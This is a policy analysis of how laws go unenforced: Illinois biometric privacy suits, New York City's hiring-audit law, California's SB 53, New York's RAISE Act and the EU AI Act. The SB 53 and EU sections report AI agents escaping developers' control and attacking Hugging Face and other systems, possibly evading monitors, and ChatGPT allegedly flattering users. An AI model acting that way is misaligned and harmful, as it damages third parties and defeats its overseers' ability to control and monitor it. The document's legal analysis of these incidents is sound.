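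## Two laws that sat unused: Illinois biometric privacy and New York City hiring audits

Some laws go unused for years even though no court has blocked them. Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, and nobody filed a class action under it until 2015. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, on 5 July 2023, and by 5 December 2026 it had apparently announced no fine or lawsuit under it. BIPA lets individuals sue, whereas Local Law 144 leaves enforcement to a single city agency. Lawyers in Illinois used BIPA heavily once they discovered it, and Legal Dive reported in 2023 that plaintiffs had filed more than 2,000 suits since 2018.

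### Seven quiet years in Illinois

BIPA covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, face or hand. With a few exceptions, a company may collect this data only if it notifies the person, gets written consent and publishes a schedule for destroying the data, according to Duane Morris' *Privacy Class Actions Gained Momentum, Increasing In Number And Sophistication* (2024). Many employers have staff clock in by fingerprint, and an employer that never asked for written consent can owe each employee up to $5,000.

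Maatman, Ahlering and Karasik (2019), lawyers who track workplace class actions, counted 15 such cases under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) from 2008 to 2016. Duane Morris gives an average of about two lawsuits a year for the same period, but this is misleading because, if the first class action came in 2015, all 15 came in 2015 and 2016.

BIPA's private right of action took about seven years to produce a case, compared with four months for the federal spam law, which officials were ready to enforce. Private lawyers need to expect payment, so they had little reason to sue under BIPA until someone had won money under it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *A Bad Match*, a business lobby's critique of the law, dates the change to 2016, when a court approved the first class-wide settlement. Legal Dive reports that one plaintiffs' law firm began filing cases around 2017.

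In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court made these suits much easier to bring by holding in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that plaintiffs did not have to show actual harm. A company that broke one of the Act's rules could owe damages even if nobody had misused the data. By that June, Maatman and colleagues had counted about 161 class actions for the year, more than twice the total for 2017.

Researchers disagree about how large the jump was. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce counted nearly 300 suits in 2019, almost four times as many as in 2018. Harger's *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, a study for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found 134, up from nine the year before. *Rosenbach* accelerated an existing trend by the first count but practically started one by the second. The Chamber of Commerce's figure fits better with the count by Maatman and colleagues, who found more cases filed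 by June than Harger found in the whole year.

The most regular figures for later years cover only federal courts. They come from Biometric Update's *BIPA filings in federal court down*, which reports Bloomberg Law data, and Bloomberg Government's *Employees Fought for Biometric Privacy From AI in 2023* (2024).

| Year | Class actions, Maatman and colleagues | Suits in Illinois, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Cases, Harger | Federal suits, Biometric Update and Bloomberg Government |
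|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 2015–2016 | 15 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 80 or fewer | – | – | – |
| 2018 | – | About 75 | 9 | – |
| 2019 | About 161 by June | Nearly 300 | 134 | – |
| 2020 | – | – | 209 | Nearly 90 |
| 2021 | – | – | – | About 75 |
| 2022 | – | – | – | 73 |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 81 |
| 2024, first quarter | – | – | – | 13 |

The federal column looks flat after 2020, but the litigation was still growing overall. Duane Morris found more than five times as many class actions in 2022 as in 2018. Most of the growth was in state courts, partly because of lawyers' tactics. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, a limit that does not apply in Illinois courts after *Rosenbach*. Defendants therefore tried to move cases to federal court, and plaintiffs narrowed their claims to keep them in state court, according to the National Law Review's *2021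 Year in Review*.

### Damages for every scan

The Illinois Supreme Court increased companies' potential liability again on 17 February 2023. Latrina Cothron had sued White Castle, a hamburger chain, over fingerprint scans, and the federal appeals court in Chicago had asked the state court whether a company broke the Act only the first time it scanned someone without consent or every time.

In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle had estimated that this reading could cost it up to $17 billion. *Each Scan an Accrual* notes that the majority acknowledged the figure but thought the text of the Act left it no choice. In *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court had treated the sweeping effects of a broad reading as a reason against it. In the same month as *Cothron*, the Illinois court gave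 plaintiffs five years to sue.

Lawyers responded to the decision within weeks. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Cases Jump 65% After Seminal Ruling* (2023) counted 74 new suits in Illinois state courts in the two months before it and 122 in the two months after. The 74 suits alone match the number filed in federal courts in all of 2022.

By then companies had agreed to more than $1 billion in settlements over the previous decade, according to Duane Morris (2024). The jury in the first BIPA trial awarded roughly a quarter of that amount. A federal court provisionally approved TikTok's $92 million settlement in October 2021.

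Illinois legislators cut the damages 532 days after *Cothron*, in an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* explains that courts must now count violations per person and per method of collection, not per scan. The legislature did not specify whether the change applied to suits already filed.

Three federal trial judges decided that the amendment did not apply retroactively. In one of the cases, Reginald Clay said that the railway Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* calculates that per-scan damages would have entitled Clay alone to $7.5 million. Under the amendment, he could recover at most $5,000.

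The appeals court in Chicago reversed all three decisions on 1 April 2026, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) gives the court's reasoning that the amendment changed only what a plaintiff could recover, not the standards for liability. Illinois courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state law, so they could still disagree.

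Under the definition used here, the amendment did not narrow BIPA, because companies still need the same consent for the same scans. It only reduced what they could owe for violations. *Rosenbach* and *Cothron* did not widen the Act's reach either, because neither ruling made any new conduct unlawful. A forecast of reach alone would have missed most of what companies cared about.

The Act came to cover more activity as technology changed. Bloomberg Government found that employees filed more federal BIPA suits than consumers did for two consecutive quarters in 2023, and that AI was at issue in most of the employees' cases. The Act's 2008 definitions cover voiceprints and face scans, so its existing duties applied to employers that adopted AI tools to monitor staff.

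### What New York City asked of employers

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, postponed the start twice while it wrote detailed rules. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or sorts people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results online and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

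The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can comply by publishing it.

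Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the department's test, the law applies if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment. An employer that weighs the score equally with an interview falls outside the law. Two companies could therefore use the same software but have different duties, and an applicant could not tell which one the law covered.

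### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested how much of this a job seeker could see. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students they had trained searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates.

The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Those rates may overstate how common publication was, because the researchers deliberately included some employers they already knew had posted audits. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

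An employer with no audit online may not use such software, may have decided that its use falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring its duties, so the low numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a situation in which outsiders can count the companies that comply but not those that don't. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Another said it used hiring software elsewhere but avoided it for New York jobs because of the law. Employers can decide for themselves whether the rule applies, which gives them even more control than SB 53 gives AI developers, who write their own safety policies.

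Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. An audit that shows a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which could cost much more than the city's fines. At the top rate, fines for one continuing violation would total $547,500 a year. In a companion study, some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Selective publication fits these numbers well, though Wright and colleagues could not rule out other explanations.

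### The city checked 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement, which concluded that the system was ineffective. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed officials, made test complaints by telephone and repeated the department's compliance check of 32 companies. The department had found one problem. In the same material the auditors found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who did them, their data and methods, and the way companies posted them.

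The department had taken the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which listed employers that had posted audits. Its check therefore covered only employers that had already done something to comply.

The city was supposed to find the others through complaints, but it received hardly any. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the number as "very few", and a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts it at two in two years. Many applicants would not have known that software had scored them, and those who tried to complain might not have got through. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department, and according to Timko and Schmidt, staff told one caller to complain to the employer.

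Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's auditors disagreed, saying the department could look for violations without a complaint but rarely did. It also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help assess hiring tools. Timko and Schmidt add that the department's few enforcement actions lacked detail, and that it had not checked whether companies fixed the faults. This suggests the actions were warnings rather than fines.

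In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Because it received almost no complaints, it could hardly have found such evidence that way. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, and closer reviews that could include interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found.

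### A more aggressive agency in 2026

The department changed direction a few weeks later, when Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office and put Sam Levine in charge of it. Levine had run consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists the department's cases under its new leadership through early April. The city sued Motoclick, a delivery platform, over couriers' pay, and settled with other food delivery platforms for more than $5 million. It also won a judgment, including more than $2.2 million in penalties, against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the listed cases involved Local Law 144, although that law also applies to employment agencies.

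The department's new cases were about wage and fee violations, which are easier to prove than a flawed bias audit. It also lacked the kind of experience with hiring software that the FTC had with spam.

A first case has become more likely since then. In a speech around the start of October, Levine said that the city's approach to AI would emphasise enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* in The Chief, a newspaper for the city's workers. By November, the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and was paying particular attention to decisions made by algorithms, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advised companies to list their hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) ordered a study of how algorithms and automated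 hiring tools affect employees.

### How much the right to sue explains

Who may sue explains only part of the difference between the two laws. A worker who scans a finger at a time clock knows the scan happened and can check whether there was a consent form, but a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether software produced a score, let alone how much weight it carried. Damages under BIPA also go to the plaintiffs, while fines under Local Law 144 go to the city.

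Still, a private right of action would probably have produced some cases in New York. A plaintiff in a lawsuit can demand internal documents, and these would show how the employer used the score. Neither the students nor the city's check of posted audits could establish that.

The two kinds of law also need different forecasts once they have gone unused for several years. By the end of 2014, BIPA had existed for six years without a class action, and extrapolating from that record would have suggested that it would stay unused. Five years later, lawyers were filing nearly 300 suits a year, and no amendment explained the increase. Any lawyer in Illinois could have started the litigation earlier by showing that suits under the Act were profitable. Local Law 144 has so far gone three years and five months without a case, and outside lawyers cannot start one, so the first case depends on one commissioner's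 priorities.

Other states have legislated without waiting for a case. Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 draws on laws such as New York's, according to Cunningham and Witt, but it requires notices and no audits. Its rules on hiring tools take effect on 1 October 2027. The bill also lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim. Connecticut employers may therefore gain some protection by running the kind of test that New York employers might prefer not to publish.

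## California's SB 53 in its first year

Like New York City's hiring law, SB 53 is enforced by a single public office. By 5 December 2026, California's law had been in force for 338 days, and Attorney General Rob Bonta had not sued anyone under it. He had more possible grounds for a case than the city's officials did. A watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law in three model releases, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Bonta sued over the attack, but under much older laws.

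### What developers must do

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate the most powerful AI models. Governor Newsom had vetoed a different safety bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Legislators trimmed SB 53 to satisfy opponents. A California Assembly committee analysis records that they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer.

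The final law distinguishes two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous year. Both groups have some duties, but the heaviest ones fall on the large developers:

- A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must review it every year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* lists some of the required contents, including internal governance, protection of unreleased model weights and plans for responding to incidents.
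- Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on what the model can do and how people may use it. Large developers must add the results of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part.
- Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Ordinary reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that also coordinates disaster relief.
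- Large developers must send the same office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The default is every three months, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.
- Developers may not retaliate against staff who report serious risks, and large ones must run an anonymous reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, which is the only kind of private case the law allows.

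Under the penalty clause, section 22757.15, a large developer can be fined if it does not publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, does not report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can bring the civil action to recover it. The clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under this section for failing to report incidents, although they are also required to report them.

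Penalizing the fourth failure makes each company's own policy enforceable. Two developers could behave identically, but only the one that had promised to do better would break the law. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising little.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether developers keep their promises, so officials would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the same design, arguing that disclosure and incident reports leave room for experiment and let the state write rules for risks that have actually appeared.

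The Reason Foundation's argument depends on evidence of those risks reaching the state. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether it does, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will start releasing anonymised summaries in 2027, and until then the public will not know how many reports, if any, developers filed in 2026.

The visible record of the law's first eleven months is mostly one of accusations against a single company.

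| Date | Days in force | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 0 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 10 February | 40 | Press reports a first accusation, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex |
| May | – | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| July | – | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 August | 232 | OpenAI asks California to extend the law |
| 14 September | 256 | Press reports three further alleged violations by OpenAI |
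| End of September | About 270 | Bonta subpoenas OpenAI |
| 14 October | 286 | Eight other states sue OpenAI under consumer protection law |
| 16 November | 319 | Bonta sues OpenAI under general law |
| 5 December | 338 | Still no case under SB 53 |

### The missing risk tiers

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. A watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

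In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made a more detailed accusation about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May. In the framework, OpenAI committed to assessing every new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, and each tier would have its own safeguards.

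OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the safety documents for all three give no tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. The company called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices match regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI therefore released Astra without a published rating for the risk that its own agents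 had demonstrated about two months earlier.

A court would first have to decide which document is OpenAI's "frontier AI framework" under SB 53. OpenAI's reply suggests that it sees the May document as a guide to its policies and that its actual commitments are elsewhere. That position will be hard to defend if the May document commits OpenAI to assigning tiers and OpenAI published it to comply with the law.

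The state would also need to know what OpenAI did internally, because the company may have assigned tiers without publishing them. In that case, it might still have breached the separate duty to publish the results of its risk assessments. The subpoena power matters either way, because the Midas Project could see only what OpenAI published.

The possible penalty is modest. Three violations would cost at most $3 million. If a judge counted each of the four ratings missing from each release as a separate violation, the maximum would be $12 million. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the first case would have to settle that as well.

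The allegations do show that SB 53 is easier for outsiders to monitor than the hiring law. Researchers in New York could not tell whether an employer without a published audit was breaking the law or was not covered by it. OpenAI is clearly a large frontier developer, and anyone can compare its published promises with its published assessments. However, the Midas Project cannot take its findings to court.

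### Why the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported

California officials concluded that the July attack on Hugging Face did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that those did not trigger the law either.

The result follows from the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four events:

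- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury"; or
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

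The July attack did not fit the third event, which requires death or injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but they stole access and data, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

The second event caused far less harm than the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the thresholds as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The legislature had anticipated this kind of conduct, because the definition also refers to cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and to models that evade their developers' control.

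The fourth event is the easiest to argue for, since it requires no injury. If the agents hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors, the state could have argued that they deceived their developer. OpenAI could answer that breaking out of a test environment is different from deceiving the people who run it, and that one attack on a software platform does not show a materially greater risk of mass casualties. It might also rely on the exception for tests designed to elicit deception, although a test of hacking skill may not qualify. State officials apparently did not find the case for the fourth event persuasive, and no court has considered it.

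The deadline also has a weakness: it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, when the victim told it.

In August, OpenAI proposed changes that would address both problems. It asked California to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would have counted under this definition without any injury. The proposal is still quite narrow, since an agent that damaged a system without exposing confidential data might fall outside it.

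State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have required reports of some incidents that increased the risk of critical harm without causing it, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. The July attack would probably have fit that definition more easily.

The gap matters more for SB 53 than for an ordinary safety rule because the law's main purpose is to gather evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a way out of a dilemma between acting too early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting, which leaves the public exposed. The state trusts developers to manage risk and collects information that will help it decide what to do next. The required reports provided no information about the most important incident of the law's first year. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that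 California will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

### California's case against OpenAI

Although the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, SB 53 could still apply, because the law also makes a developer liable for breaking its own framework, whether or not an incident follows. When Bonta sued on 16 November, his lawyers alleged that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is very close to the wording of the penalty clause. But they did not connect the allegation to that clause. The caption cites only the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the complaint's introduction does not name SB 53.

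SB 53 could still play a part in the case. The unfair competition law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as unfair competition, which lawyers call borrowing. Bonta could borrow SB 53 by arguing that OpenAI broke its published framework and so acted unlawfully. The claim would still arise under the unfair competition law, so it would not count as the first enforcement of SB 53. But the judge might have to decide what a framework requires, and could then interpret SB 53 for the first time.

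The rest of the state's argument does not rely on any AI law. The state accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls. According to the complaint, the company removes safeguards from its models during experiments and missed signs before the Hugging Face attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges similar attacks that came to light later, including on code databases, foreign government databases holding health information, and OpenAI's own infrastructure.

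OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is a weak legal defence. The response could even help the state's public nuisance claim, which depends on showing a danger to the community at large.

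Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or try to restrain them with written instructions. If so, other developers have reason to watch California's case against OpenAI closely.

The choice of law changes what a court can do to OpenAI.

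| | SB 53 | Unfair competition | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | One of the four listed failures | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Unreasonable interference with the rights of a community or many people |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
| Order to change conduct | Not in the penalty clause | Injunction | Order to end the nuisance |
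| Who can bring the claim | Attorney General | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, people who lost money or property | Mainly public officials |

The maximum penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. If a court treated each of the 80 escapes as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 for each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. A company with a large consumer business could therefore face larger penalties under the unfair competition law than under SB 53.

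The state may care more about changing OpenAI's behaviour than about collecting money. Bonta wants a court to order the company to stop testing models in this way. SB 53's penalty clause allows only fines after a violation, and even the largest would be small for a leading AI developer. An injunction could restrict how OpenAI trains and tests its next models, and a judge could punish the company for ignoring it.

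General law also lets the state make broader allegations. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements too, but only about catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its framework, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the unfair competition law, the state has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive the public, whatever kind of risk they concerned. The drawback is uncertainty, because judges have decades of cases on false advertising but no established standard for how securely a company must test an AI agent.

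The caption lists no SB 53 claims, though Bonta could have added them, since California generally allows the state to seek penalties under several laws at once. He may have left them out because he lacked evidence, not because he thinks the law useless. To claim that a company broke its own framework, the state needs to know what happened inside the company, and his office was still accusing OpenAI of withholding information when it sued. The state can amend its complaint if it finds the evidence.

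### Eight more states, and a letter from fifteen

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that the company had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. California also sued later that year, as did Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, all eight on 14 October.

Those eight suits accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep using it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about those dangers. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

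The states rely on their ordinary consumer protection laws, but some of them want courts to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. SB 53 would not let California's Attorney General demand that. A judge may well refuse, since a chatbot's flattery is only loosely connected to research on self-improving AI, and an injunction should normally fit the violation that a plaintiff has proved.

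These eight cases should be counted as something closer to one. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states had coordinated, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. Many of the claims also resemble those that state attorneys general had just settled with Meta in August. As with the FTC and spam, officials moved quickly on a new product because they had recently brought similar cases.

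Fifteen attorneys general had also written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They told it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the signatories, who include the attorneys general of five of the eight states that sued in October. The letter cited consumer protection and data privacy laws, so they could threaten OpenAI over its testing without having a frontier AI law of their own. However, the letter was not an enforcement action, and the October suits did not centre on the attack.

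### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted the same basic design as SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, groups SB 53 with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills.

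New York narrowed its AI law, the RAISE Act, before its effective date of January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The agreement cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, removed the deployment ban and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

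The two laws now cover much the same companies, since New York adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, so a company must meet the shorter deadline whenever both laws apply. The maximum penalty in New York rises from $1 million for the first violation to $3 million for each later one, but in California it stays at $1 million.

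The most important difference may be who enforces the law. In both states only the Attorney General can sue, but New York is also creating an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers, can write rules and must report on them every year. California splits these tasks. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, its Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, and its Attorney General has to find violations on its own.

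New York's permanent office could shorten the wait for a first case, because its staff will read the frameworks and compare them with what developers do. But it could lengthen the wait if it settles problems privately, as financial regulators often do with the firms they supervise, because developers may then change their behaviour without the state ever filing a suit. Experience with New York City's hiring law shows that putting a department in charge is not enough if it waits for complaints.

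Illinois's law shares its design with California's and New York's, so the three will not provide independent tests. Developers will probably write one framework for all of them, and a court ruling on compelled disclosure in one state would immediately affect arguments in the others. Officials will also copy one another. If Bonta wins an early ruling on what a framework requires a developer to do, New York's lawyers can cite it in their first case, although it would not bind a New York court.

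## The EU AI Act and the record of earlier EU digital laws

The European Union legislated on powerful AI models before any American state did. Its AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, but by 5 December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not fined anyone under it, and national authorities do not appear to have either. Forecasters can also use the record of fines under three older EU digital laws.

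### Duties first, fines later

The Act takes effect in stages, and some duties apply before regulators can punish violations of them. The table combines the dates in Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* with the maximum fines in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. Each maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Duties | Apply from | Maximum fine |
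|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as harmful manipulation and social scoring | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people about chatbots and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk systems for hiring, credit, education and similar uses | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
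| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The second row matters most to AI developers. A general-purpose model is one that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. All providers of such models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

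These duties began in August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. Enforcement of the banned practices also lagged. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the penalties chapter applied from August 2025, but the chapter that gives authorities their investigative powers did not apply until a year later.

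The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. As in Colorado, legislators delayed rules on hiring and lending software before anyone could enforce them. But the EU kept the substance of those rules and did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

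The Commission's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, AI systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems, and many countries were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

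### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others were about copyright and training data, and were aimed particularly at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office.

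The July attack on Hugging Face happened just before the office gained its powers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company's blog post. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

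By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

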